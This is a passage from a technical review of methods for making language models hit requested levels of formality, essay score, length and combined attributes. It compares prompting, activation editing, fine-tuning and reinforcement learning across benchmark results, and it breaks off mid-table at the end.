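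Individual responses can also be far from the requested level even when their average is close to it. With chosen phrases, GPT-4's responses at a single formality setting had a standard deviation of 1.07, so a user who requested level 5 could easily get a response closer to 4 or 6.

### Rubrics and graded examples

A rubric describes each level of a quality. For formality, level 1 might allow slang and contractions, level 2 contractions but no slang, and level 3 neither. A request for level 3 then has a definite meaning, even for a model that wasn't trained on the scale. But a text can meet every condition and still not seem formal to a reader.

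*SWIM* (Do, Kontak and Sachan, 2026) tested rubrics on stronger models than Zhou and colleagues used. The models had to imitate student essays that would earn given scores for traits such as content, organization and word choice. These scores reflect skill rather than style, but they also depend on judgment, and the essay collection came with an official rubric and human scores.

Do and colleagues tested two prompts, each with and without five scored student essays as examples. One prompt described only how strong and weak writers differ on each trait. The other gave the rubric's description of the exact score requested. For a score of 4 out of 6 on organization, it described a satisfactory essay with a basic introduction, body and conclusion.

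An automated essay scorer then rated the results. The researchers measured agreement between requested and predicted scores with *quadratic weighted kappa*, a version of Cohen's kappa in which a miss of two levels counts four times as much as a miss of one. Perfect agreement is 1 and chance is 0:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between strong and weak | 0.510 | 0.187 | 0.005 |
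| Contrast + five examples | 0.577 | 0.277 | 0.036 |
| Description of requested level | 0.544 | 0.323 | 0.027 |
| Description + five examples | 0.574 | 0.422 | 0.153 |

Adding graded essays as examples improved every result. Combined with level descriptions, they more than doubled GPT-5.4's agreement. Once prompts included examples, Claude did equally well with or without level descriptions, so graded essays may convey much of what a description would. Neither examples nor descriptions helped Qwen much.

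Fine-tuning on scored essays helped Qwen far more, raising its agreement to 0.501 on the same test essays. The average over five splits of the data was 0.474, below Claude's best prompted result. Reinforcement learning that rewarded essays for matching the requested scores then raised Qwen's agreement to 0.618, and a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached 0.674. So a strong prompted model outperformed small models with ordinary fine-tuning, but not those trained directly on the scorer. Nobody gave Claude or GPT-5.4 the same training, so the results don't show how much they would have gained from it.

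Prompting worked better for content than for other aspects of writing. When Claude was prompted with descriptions and examples, its agreement averaged 0.695 on traits related to content, but only 0.458 on organization, word choice, sentence fluency and conventions. Do and colleagues suggest that models trained to write polished text have trouble writing badly in a realistic way. However, prompting beat both kinds of training on the assignment with the longest essays and the fewest of them.

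### Editing activations toward a target score

A prompt or a fixed steering vector can't adjust to how an answer is turning out. *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces Pre-Control, a method that predicts an answer's final score and makes corrections while the model is still writing it.

The first step is to define a target score τ between 0 and 1. For example, a score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4 becomes τ = 0.5. The aim is then to minimize (R − τ)², where R is the response's score on the same 0-to-1 scale. This penalizes overshooting the target as much as undershooting it by the same amount, whereas most reward-based methods only push scores upward.

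The scorer, a reward model called ArmoRM, evaluates finished responses, so it can't guide a half-written one. The second step trains a small network, the *value function* V, to predict the final score from the language model's last layer of activations, h. Zhang and colleagues had the language model answer each training prompt once and had ArmoRM score the answers. They then used *temporal-difference learning*, in which the network learns partly from its own later predictions. At token t of a response with T tokens, V learns to predict

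G_t = (1 − λ) Σ λ^(n−1) · V(h_{t+n}) + λ^(T−t−1) · r,

where the sum runs over n from 1 to T − t − 1, r is the final score and λ is 0.9. Three tokens before the end, the next two predictions have weights of 0.1 and 0.09, and the final score has a weight of 0.81. If the predictions are 0.6 and 0.7 and the final score is 0.5, then G_t is 0.528. Near the start of a long response, the later predictions carry almost all the weight.

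The third step happens while the model writes. At each token, the software moves the activations in the direction that brings the prediction closer to the target:

h ← h − α · ∇(V(h) − τ)².

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to h, and α sets the size of the correction. Suppose V predicts 0.9 and the target is 0.5. If V is linear and α makes each correction halve the gap, the prediction moves to 0.7, 0.6, 0.55 and so on until it is close enough. For several attributes, Pre-Control adds up their squared gaps.

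Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini on HelpSteer2's five attributes and on five qualities of code, such as readability and explanation. They counted a success only if all five rounded scores matched the target, and only for prompts where the model's ordinary response had missed it. Besides prompting, they compared three methods that change activations. ITI adds a fixed vector, MAT-Steer combines vectors for several attributes, and RE-Control uses a value function but only pushes scores upward. These are the success rates for Llama, with the HelpSteer2 targets in the order helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity:

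| Target | Prompting | ITI | RE-Control | MAT-Steer | Pre-Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | 5.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 8.0% |
| HelpSteer2: 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 6.6% |
| Code: all 3 | 6.8% | 12.7% | 7.5% | 13.6% | 17.5% |
| Code: all 2 | 6.1% | 6.8% | 6.6% | 16.7% | 30.7% |

Pre-Control also had the highest success rate on all four targets with Phi-4-mini, but it missed the HelpSteer2 targets more than 90% of the time. For the first target, prompting and Pre-Control barely reduced the total distance across the five attributes, from 2.19 points with no control to 2.17 and 2.16 respectively. The clearest gain was on code with a target of 2 for every score, where Pre-Control reduced the distance from 2.95 to 1.95 and prompting reduced it only to 2.85.

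The prompting baseline was also weak. Its instructions defined each attribute but used one scale for all of them, from "completely unsatisfactory" at 0 to "excellent" at 4. That scale makes little sense for verbosity, where a 2 should mean a moderate amount of detail. The prompt also asked for a "high-quality response" even when the target was mediocre code. Prompting with a separate rubric for each attribute would have been a stronger test.

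Prompting worked better when the model could see its first answer and try again. For the lower HelpSteer2 target, total successes rose from about 28 to over 50, compared with about 65 for Pre-Control after three rounds. Pre-Control also used about four times as much compute as prompting and requires access to the model's activations.

### The advantage of optimizing the scorer

ArmoRM produced the scores used both to train Pre-Control's value function and to judge whether Pre-Control had succeeded. As with Rewards-in-Context, a response could count as a success because of a scoring error. A prompted model would have only the written definitions of the attributes, so some of Pre-Control's lead over prompting may come from fitting ArmoRM's scoring more closely rather than from controlling the attributes better.

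That advantage probably doesn't explain the whole gain. ITI and RE-Control also learned from reward scores, but neither did better than prompting on the first HelpSteer2 target. Aiming at a specific score seems to help as well. Measuring how much of the gain is real requires a scorer that wasn't used in training.

Do and colleagues ran such a check on their reinforcement learning, which had the same problem. The scorer they used for evaluation also predicted the scores in the reward, which was 1 − |predicted score − requested score| / range for each trait, averaged over the traits. On that scorer, reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5-7B's agreement by 0.144 over fine-tuning alone. The improvement was 0.119 on a scorer with a different design and 0.146 on one trained on separate essays, so most of the gain was not specific to the original scorer. But all three scorers learned from the same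 essay collection, so they could share its biases.

The essays themselves give more reason for caution. Do and colleagues counted errors per 100 words in essays with low target scores:

| Source | Spelling errors | Grammar errors | Capitalization errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real students | 4.22 | 1.04 | 0.65 |
| Claude, contrast prompt | 6.31 | 1.15 | 12.57 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
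| Fine-tuning + reinforcement learning | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Reinforcement learning improved agreement on conventions, the trait most closely tied to writing errors, but the essays had even fewer of these errors than before. The model apparently learned other ways to get a low score. Claude, by contrast, filled its essays with capitalization errors that real students rarely make.

Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Do and colleagues report human ratings, so there is no human confirmation that optimizing toward a target score brings text closer to the level a reader would recognize. Other studies provide human evidence for looser kinds of control. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people's ratings of emotional intensity rose with steering strength for five of six emotions. Ratings for fear rose from 0.85 to 4.80, while those for surprise hardly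 changed. This shows that steering can noticeably move a quality in the right direction, but not that it can hit a requested level.

*From Words to Widgets* came closer to testing precision. Twelve people tried to reproduce target texts using either plain prompts or adjustable controls such as sliders, and two human raters checked the results against four criteria. Texts made with the controls averaged 3.61 out of 4, and those made with plain prompts averaged 3.31. But the raters only marked each criterion as met or not met, and some criteria concerned the audience or format, so the raters did not have to distinguish a formality level of 3 from a level of 4.

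## Hitting an exact length

It is easier to check whether a response has 200 words than whether it has reached formality 3, because software can count words, while people and scorers may disagree about formality. If numeric conditioning is more precise than natural-language instructions, the advantage should be easiest to see with length.

The strictest measure, *exact match*, counts only responses that have precisely the requested number of words. Other measures accept a response within ten words or 10% of the target. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, give partial credit. If a response misses its target by a fraction d of the requested length, its length score is

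- 100 · e^(−5d) if it is too short;
- 100 · e^(−2d) if it is too long.

For a 100-word request, a 90-word response scores 61 and a 110-word response scores 82. The penalty for overshooting is smaller because a user can delete extra text.

LIFEBench combines 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese with ten target lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese). Of the 26 models in the original test, 23 scored below 60 when asked for an exact length. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 75.4. Upper limits were much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90.

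### Why models miss

A model writes in tokens, and a word can take one token or several. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Ruler*, partly blame this mismatch for the difficulty of hitting an exact length. They also point out that most training teaches a model to predict the next token, with no objective for the length of the whole response.

The model also has to keep track of how much it has written. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, gave three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters their own summaries and asked how long each one was. The errors were larger for longer summaries. Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, found that eleven models were right at least 95% of the time about the length of sentences of one or two words, but less than 20% of the time, on average, for sentences of ten. Xie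 and Lee asked for the number of "tokens" but took the number of words as the correct answer, which may explain some of the errors.

Some models don't seem to count at all. When Zhang, Zhou and colleagues asked models to report the length of what they had just written, GLM-4-9B-Chat repeated the length it had been asked for, even when its text was much longer or shorter.

A good ending also takes planning, because the last sentence has to start when the right number of words remains. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *LARFT* that a linear probe could partly predict the final length of a Qwen2.5-7B response from the activations at its first token alone, starting from about the tenth of the model's 28 layers. The model therefore encodes a rough length at the start of the response, but that isn't precise enough for it to stop at word 200.

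### Length as a mix of two embeddings

Samuel, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *CIE*, replace the written number with an embedding. Their method, control through interpolated embeddings, learns one embedding for the shortest allowed length and one for the longest. A request for c words becomes a weighted mix of the two:

e(c) = α · e_short + (1 − α) · e_long, where α = (c_max − c) / (c_max − c_min).

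Suppose the bounds are 20 and 200 words. For a 65-word target, α is 135/180, so the mix is 0.75 of the short embedding plus 0.25 of the long one. For a 110-word target, it is half of each. Software appends the mixed embedding to the user's instruction, and the model processes it like any other token embedding.

Training resembles SteerLM's third step. Samuel and colleagues took ordinary questions and answers, set c to each answer's word count, and fine-tuned the model to produce the answer. They compared the fine-tuned model with the untrained one, which they asked to respond "in exactly" the given number of words. They tried three prompts for this request and kept the best, since rewording a request can change how well a model follows it.

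| Model | Exact, prompted | Exact, CIE | Within 10%, prompted | Within 10%, CIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 9.5% | 38.9% | 72.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.8% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 47.5% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 4.6% | 9.8% | 16.6% | 67.8% |

CIE brought many more answers close to the target length, but fewer than a tenth of answers matched it exactly. For a 65-word request, "within 10%" means 59 to 71 words. Llama did not match the exact length more often on this test, but its rate rose from 3.2% to 5.1% on another test that asked each question at ten lengths. These are small models from 2024, and two of them followed plain length requests very badly, which left a lot of room for improvement.

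The prompted models also had no training on length, so the table can't separate the benefit of the embedding from the benefit of the extra training. A comparison with Ruler comes closer to separating them, because both methods involve training. Ruler adds nine new tokens to the model's vocabulary, for lengths of 10, 30, 50, 80, 150, 300, 500, 700 and more than 800 words. Li and colleagues inserted the matching token before each of about 121,000 training responses. For the eight fixed lengths, they used only responses within about five words of the target.

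Samuel and colleagues trained CIE and Ruler on their own data and tested them on short targets. Llama-3-8B came within ten words of the target 65.5% of the time with CIE and 49.2% with Ruler. CIE also led by 9 points on Gemma and 7 on Qwen. They argue that similar lengths have similar embeddings in CIE, so training on a 64-word answer also helps the model write 65-word ones, and CIE should need fewer examples of each length. Their results fit this poorly. With a quarter of the training data, CIE led Ruler by only 1.3 points on Llama. With three quarters it led by 3.5, and the large gap appeared only with the full set.

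### Training with the request in words

Neither experiment trained a model the same way but with the target length written as an ordinary number. Zhang, Du and colleagues did train models with the target written that way, and included Ruler in their comparison. Their method, LARFT (length-aware reinforcement fine-tuning), leaves the request in plain language and changes only the training.

The first part is reinforcement learning with the reward

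R = max(0, 1 − |L − c| / c),

where L is the length of the response and c is the length requested. A 130-word response to a 100-word request earns 0.7. The model writes four responses to each prompt, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. With rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7, so the first response becomes more likely and the last two less likely.

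The second part teaches counting. After writing each response, the model rereads it and states how many words it contains, and training corrects the answer. A response that failed the first task by missing its target by 200 words is still a good example for this one. The counting task is weighted most heavily at the start of training and is phased out by the end.

The training set had 8,732 requests for lengths from 10 to 4,000 words. The table shows length scores on LIFEBench, without the targets above 4,000 words:

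| Method | Control signal | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Words | 46.0 | 53.8 | 40.9 | 43.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Words | 26.9 | 30.1 | 29.0 | 42.6 |
| Ruler | Length tokens | 28.9 | 31.8 | 28.9 | 33.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Words | 54.1 | 70.9 | 64.0 | 67.4 |
| LARFT | Words | 66.4 | 80.6 | 69.8 | 77.5 |

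The kind of training mattered far more than the control signal. Supervised fine-tuning made every model worse at hitting the requested length, whether the request came as words or as special tokens. Reinforcement learning improved every model without any special signal. Supervised fine-tuning, like the original SteerLM, does not penalize missed requests. A penalty for missing the requested length is easy to add because the reward depends only on a word count.

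Ruler was at a disadvantage here because LIFEBench requests lengths such as 1,024 and 2,048 words, and Ruler has only one token for everything above 800. CIE can represent any length between its bounds, but it wasn't part of the comparison. Reinforcement learning might improve CIE as well, so the result doesn't rule out some benefit from a numeric embedding.

Training on the counting task alone changed scores little, from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. But when reinforcement learning followed, the models scored 3.9 points higher on average than with reinforcement learning alone, and training on both tasks together added another 3.0. Learning to count seems to help only when the model is also trained to use that information.

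The training lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.5% to 74.5%, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it about as much. The other three models lost at most about 2.5 points on that test. A judge model's ratings of long responses stayed level or improved, so the models weren't simply padding their text to reach the target.

### Countdown markers

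A model that can't keep count internally may be able to do so by writing the count in its output. Xie and Lee wrote a prompt that instructs the model to put a number before every word, counting down from the requested length. A three-word response would look something like "(3) Rain (2) fell (1) overnight. (0)". Software then removes the numbers. The model doesn't have to keep track of its position internally, because the last number it wrote is always nearby in the text.

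They tested the prompt on 175 varied requests from MT-Bench-LI, a version of MT-Bench with target lengths. A judge model also rated the quality of each answer, with a plain request for the exact length as the baseline:

| Model | Exact, plain request | Exact, countdown | Quality, plain request | Quality, countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% | 74.9% | 4.84 | 4.06 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4% | 63.4% | 5.24 | 5.22 |
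| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.6% | 73.7% | 5.73 | 5.03 |
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 80.6% | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.3% | 40.6% | 3.65 | 3.98 |

These exact-match rates are far higher than any CIE achieved, and they required no training. Most of the models are much larger than those in the CIE experiments, but size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the untrained GPT-4.1 hit the exact length about as rarely as Llama-3-8B did.

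With the countdown, Qwen3-8B hit the exact length far more often, but its average error rose from 23 words to 464. A few extremely long responses could explain this. On LIFEBench, where targets run into the thousands, GPT-4.1's exact matches rose only from 4.5% to 39.1%, though its length score rose from 62.9 to 85.9.

GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 also wrote worse answers with the countdown. Xie and Lee recovered quality by having GPT-4.1 write a free draft first and then rewrite it with the countdown, all in one response. The model hit the exact length 66.9% of the time, and its quality score rose to 5.33, higher than with the plain request.

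If each marker takes three tokens, a 300-word answer needs about 900 tokens for markers on top of roughly 400 for the words. A preliminary draft adds about 400 more.

### Plain requests to newer models

Newer models still struggle to hit exact lengths. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, ran a version of LIFEBench with targets measured in tokens (32 to 1,024) instead of words. For exact targets, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning scored 53.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro 49.3, and GPT-5.4 with reasoning 47.8. GPT-4o, a much older model, scored 35.5. The new models nearly always satisfied requests for "at least" a given length but missed exact targets by 66% to 135% on average, so they were mostly writing too much.

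That test is harder than an ordinary request. A model can't detect where its tokens begin and end, and people rarely ask for a number of tokens. A model that treated tokens as words would also write too much. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well these models would handle a request for 200 words.

Reasoning did help both Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 35.5 without it, and GPT-5.4, which scored 37.4. It lets a model draft, count and revise before answering. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in 2025, but the revisions only partly fixed short responses and did not work for very long ones.

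For the strongest models of late 2026, the best evidence concerns upper limits. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, asked 20 models to write military planning briefs of no more than 3,000 words. Seven of the models never went over the limit, while others did so almost every time:

| Model | Briefs over 3,000 words | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 of 50 | 2,333 |
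| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 30 | 2,034 |
| Kimi K3 | 10 of 30 | 2,819 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 23 of 30 | 3,315 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27 of 30 | 3,654 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 of 30 | 5,239 |

General capability doesn't explain this pattern. Muse Spark 1.3 wrote the best briefs in the study but usually exceeded the limit, and Claude Sonnet 5 kept to it while the larger Opus 5 did not. Exceeding the limit didn't help, because the researchers cut everything after word 3,000 before grading. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit, so a plain instruction cut its length by two-thirds. With the limit, its briefs were all between 2,146 and 2,504 words, which is consistent but well short of the number in the prompt.

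Short ranges are easier to hit. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Kimi-K2.6 and Gemma-4-31B stayed within a stated range, such as 30 to 60 words, in every critique they wrote. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, an older model, did so less than half the time. Neither study tested exact word counts, so they don't show how often the newest models would hit one.

### Counting with software

Software can help a model hit a target length by counting the words as the model writes. Xiao and colleagues paused the model at the end of each sentence, inserted the number of words written so far, and let it continue. The prompt explained what the numbers meant. With targets of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B's average error on summaries of government reports fell from 61 words to 21. The share of summaries within ten words of the target rose from 6% to 48%, and the quality rating barely changed. On short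 biographies, the share within ten words rose from 9% to 74%.

Inserting one number per sentence adds far less text than inserting one per word. It also leaves the sentences intact, which may be why quality held up better than it did for GPT-4.1 with the countdown. But on general questions, the models sometimes kept writing just to reach the target, and Xiao and colleagues used fine-tuning to correct this. The method also needs software that can interrupt the model as it writes.

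Checking a finished response is simpler and works with any model. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* used a loop that counted the words and had the model try again if the length was too far off. GPT-5-mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash were 7% to 12% from the requested length on average, after about two attempts per text. That is close enough for many purposes, such as a blog post, but not for a form with a strict limit.

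More attempts bring the result closer. Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5-7B, again with targets in tokens:

| Method | Passes | Average deviation | Length score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 71% | 30.9 |
| Countdown markers | 1 | 141% | 28.8 |
| Best of eight responses | 8 | 29% | 58.1 |
| Length value model | 1 | 44% | 64.8 |
| Running count between segments | 8 | 16% | 66.6 |
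| Repeated revision | 8 | 14% | 71.3 |
| Repeated revision + length value model | 8 | 6% | 83.6 |

Countdown markers did not help, perhaps because Xie and Lee designed them to count words and this test counted tokens. Qwen2.5-7B is also weaker than most of the models they used.

The *length value model* is Zhang, Yang and colleagues' own method. It is a small additional model that predicts how much text is still to come. With n tokens left, the correct prediction is

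V = −(1 − γ^n),

where γ is a constant slightly below 1. This squeezes every possible length into the range from −1 to 0. If γ is 0.99, for example, V is −0.63 with 100 tokens left and −0.39 with 50 left. At each step, the software considers the main model's most likely next tokens and picks the one whose predicted value is closest to the target. Suppose 50 tokens remain, and the candidates are "Moreover", with a prediction of −0.55, and "Finally", with −0.41. The software picks "Finally", which steers the text toward an ending.

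The main model needs no retraining, but the method requires training the small model and having access to the main model's word probabilities. Generation also took 1.9 times as long as usual, even when the small model skipped the steps where the next token was nearly certain.

### Training or extra tokens

Counting and revising can replace training for many users, but every answer then takes more tokens. A 300-word answer is roughly 400 tokens, so two attempts use about 800 and eight full passes about 3,200. A model with LARFT's training writes the answer once. Developers also use similar rewards to limit how long models reason, which can save more tokens.

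LARFT's training recipe generates four responses to each of 8,732 prompts and goes through the prompts three times, for a total of about 105,000 responses. A retry loop that averages two attempts generates one extra response per answer. If the responses are of similar length, training would generate less text overall than retrying only after about 105,000 answers, and it would take more answers to make up for the compute used to update the weights. A busy service could reach 105,000 answers in a day, but it would have to repeat the training whenever it changed models. Someone who needs a single 150-word abstract can ask for one, count the words and ask again if the length is wrong.

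## Controlling several attributes at once

A company may want its support assistant to be brief, fairly formal and friendly at the same time. Hitting several targets at once is harder than hitting one, partly because each added target is another chance to miss. If a model hits each of five target scores 60% of the time and its errors are independent, it hits all five only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Pre-Control's 8% success rate on the five HelpSteer2 attributes may therefore reflect moderate control of each one.

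Attributes are also correlated in ordinary text. Chang and colleagues point out that people often want a text to be more formal and longer, but rarely more formal and shorter. A model trained on such text tends to change both attributes when asked to change one. Llama-3.3-70B's median distance from the requested position was 0.404 when it had to move reading difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it had to move them in opposite directions, for instance to make a text harder to read but less formal.

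Requests can also compete for the same words. A joke in a two-sentence complaint takes space from the argument, and "I may be mistaken, but" makes a sentence more polite and less assertive. A skilled writer can often satisfy both requests, but fewer wordings satisfy both than either one alone.

### Two qualities in one prompt

Labroo and colleagues measured how much control a model loses when a prompt sets a second quality. They paired humor with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They chose qualities that people can easily tell apart, so a user could sensibly ask for high clarity and low politeness. Llama 3.2 11B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-14B wrote arguments for given claims, continued short stories and turned structured data into prose, with 75 test items for each task.

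For each item, the researchers first varied one quality from level 0 to level 4 without mentioning the other. They then held the other quality at a fixed level while varying the first, and repeated this for all five fixed levels. The table shows the Spearman correlation between the intended order and GPT-4.1's ranking, first for the quality alone and then with the other quality in the prompt:

| Quality (added quality), task | Llama 11B | Gemma 12B | Qwen 14B |
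|---|---|---|---|
| Humor (persuasiveness), arguments | 0.76 → 0.51 | 0.95 → 0.88 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Humor (persuasiveness), structured data | 0.73 → 0.31 | 0.94 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.84 |
| Clarity (politeness), arguments | −0.02 → 0.02 | 0.52 → 0.02 | 0.65 → 0.64 |
| Clarity (politeness), stories | 0.45 → −0.01 | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.89 → 0.74 |
| Politeness (clarity), stories | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 0.96 → 0.95 |
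| Formality (assertiveness), arguments | 0.92 → 0.56 | 0.98 → 0.97 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| Average of six qualities and three tasks | 0.69 → 0.45 | 0.89 → 0.71 | 0.91 → 0.83 |

Gemma and Qwen controlled single attributes almost equally well, but adding a second attribute reduced Gemma's performance more than twice as much as Qwen's. Good control of one attribute is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will combine two.

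In some cases, control of clarity was weak even before the prompt mentioned a second attribute. Llama's arguments showed no relation between requested and judged clarity, and Gemma's correlation on structured data was only 0.15. A further drop in these cases means little. Gemma's stories are the most convincing case of interference, because Gemma controlled clarity very well there until the prompt also mentioned politeness. Its control of politeness fell much less when the two attributes were combined.

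The loss also depended on the level of the other quality. In Gemma's descriptions of structured data, the correlation for assertiveness was 0.86 when the prompt called for the highest formality and 0.28 when it called for no formality. Such descriptions are usually formal, so informality and assertiveness are probably an unfamiliar combination in them.

In a further test, each text got its own random level of the second quality. The averages fell only a little more, to 0.40 for Llama, 0.67 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Most of the loss therefore came from adding a second request to the prompt, and less from varying its level.

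The judge may confuse qualities, for instance by rating a polite text as clearer, though Labroo and colleagues found that its choices agreed fairly well with people's. They tested only prompting, which is the biggest limitation for comparing methods. None of the models had attribute-conditioned training on these qualities, and a prompt's failure is not evidence that training would succeed.

### Training against side effects

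Chang and colleagues tested training, although their requests were in words. They treat a text as a point in a *goal space* with one coordinate per attribute: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Their main test used 64 source texts with 32 requests for each. Each request called for changes to three attributes, and the fourth was supposed to stay the same.

Larger and newer models were better calibrated, but their side effects were hardly smaller. The most successful prompt for Llama-3.1-8B gave specific instructions for each change and left out a warning not to change anything else. It reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but side effects remained severe under every prompt the researchers tried.

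Llama-3.1-8B could write better versions, but it rarely did. When software chose the best of four rewrites, the model's median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 achieved in one attempt. Further gains took many more rewrites, since doubling the number never reduced the error by more than 0.031.

Reinforcement learning made the better versions more common. As described earlier, it greatly improved calibration on reading difficulty and formality, while average side effects rose slightly. The training requests changed only one attribute at a time, so Chang and colleagues also tried the model on requests that changed both. These are the average side effects, as a share of all movement:

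| Requested changes | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |

The gap disappeared mostly because side effects grew on the easier requests, not because they shrank on the harder ones, though Chang and colleagues take its disappearance as a sign that the model had learned to control the attributes more independently. The untrained model copied some texts unchanged, which may make its results look better than they should. Even so, the table gives little reason to think that this training solved the problem.

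A version of the model rewarded only for avoiding side effects cut them to 0.025, but its miscalibration rose to 1.463, worse than the 1 it would have scored by leaving every text unchanged. A version rewarded only for calibration had side effects of 0.366, more than twice those of the model trained on the full error. To get independent controls, a developer apparently has to reward both the requested change and the absence of other changes.

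### Rare score combinations

The original SteerLM recipe has no such reward, so the model must learn from examples how scores combine. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 responses, each scored from 0 to 4 for formality and humor. A thousand have formality 4 and many have humor 4, but only five have both. A model that writes solemnly whenever it sees "formality: 4", whatever the humor score, will predict nearly all of the thousand formal responses well, so training will do little to change this behavior. If a user then requests 4 for both, the model will probably write a formal text with no jokes.

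A model might still produce the combination from what it learned about each attribute. *Seen to Unseen* (2023) tested this in dialogue, using control codes for emotion and for the type of utterance, such as a question. It removed some combinations from the training data and requested them afterwards. A model trained with CTRL's codes got the emotion right 71.3% of the time on familiar combinations and 67.3% on new ones. Its accuracy on utterance type fell further, from 43.2% to 33.5%. The codes beat ordinary fine-tuning on utterance type for familiar combinations but did worse on new ones, which suggests that the model had partly memorized the pairs. A method built to handle new combinations lost less than half a percentage point on either attribute.

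Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking and Improving Compositional Generalization of Multi-aspect Controllable Text Generation*, found that existing trained methods generally did noticeably worse on new combinations of attributes. They simulated new combinations during training, which usually helped, but by 3.64% at most.

Conditions written in words can be easier to recombine. In early work with GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues removed every length request from the training examples for one news topic, then asked for text on that topic at a given length. The model trained on commands written in words did this well. A version of FUDGE given the same kind of commands did far worse and produced poor text, so putting the conditions into words was not enough by itself. Topic and length also rarely conflict, which makes this an easier test than combining formality with humor.

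Another remedy is to create the missing examples. Rewards-in-Context does this by having the model write responses aimed at high scores on several rewards. This works only if the model can already produce some responses with the rare combination.

### Prompted and trained models on combined requests

Lorandi and Belz compared trained and prompted systems on requests for a sentiment and a topic together. This table shows how often each system got them right, with the better of two prompts for Llama 2 and Falcon:

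| System | Method | Sentiment | Topic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Trained prefixes | 85.5% | 64.9% | 53.9% |
| PPLM | Classifier adjusts the model as it writes | 59.7% | 86.6% | 51.9% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Prompting | 87.6% | 55.7% | 48.4% |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | Prompting | 67.9% | 40.7% | 29.3% |
| Multi CTG | Training for several attributes | 50.1% | 24.9% | 12.5% |

The best and worst results both came from trained methods. With two sentiments and four topics, random text would match both requests 12.5% of the time, and Multi CTG, which scored lowest, showed no control beyond that. Prior CTG scored highest, but adding a sentiment request pulled its topic score well below the 84.3% it reached when topic was the only request. Llama 2's topic score was about 56% with or without a sentiment request, so Prior CTG's lead on topic shrank from 29 points to 9. The scoring rule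 differed slightly between the two tests, but not by enough to explain this change.

The rate of meeting both requests at once was also close to the product of the separate success rates. For Llama 2, the product is 87.6% × 55.7% = 48.8%, and the observed rate was 48.4%. Failing on one attribute apparently had little effect on the chance of failing on the other.

A newer comparison also covers emotion, style and tone. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *C3TG*, avoid the need for examples of rare combinations by training a separate Llama 2 model for each attribute. Users give each attribute i a weight λ_i, and the probability of the next word z is

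P(z) ∝ Q₁(z)^(λ₁/Λ) · Q₂(z)^(λ₂/Λ) · …,

where Q_i is the model for attribute i and Λ is the sum of the weights. Suppose a user wants joy and a professional tone in equal measure. The joy model gives "yay" a probability of 0.25 and "delighted" 0.09, and the professional model gives them 0.0001 and 0.04. The combined scores are √(0.25 × 0.0001) = 0.005 for "yay" and √(0.09 × 0.04) = 0.06 for "delighted". The formula favors the word that both models find acceptable.

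Once there is a draft, classifiers score it on each attribute. Another copy of Llama 2 turns the scores into written instructions, for example to add humor while keeping the theme of courage, and the text goes through up to three rounds of rewriting. Each round aims to reduce

E = Σ α_i · |C_i − T_i| + Σ β_j · |C_j − C_j,prev|,

where C is a classifier's score, T is the target, and α and β are weights. The first sum measures the distance from the targets. The second penalizes changes to attributes that the current round is supposed to leave alone, much as Chang and colleagues' measure penalizes side effects.

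Li and colleagues tested the method on two collections of stories, and measured accuracy with classifiers:

| Method | ROCStories | WritingPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 79.0% | 75.0% |
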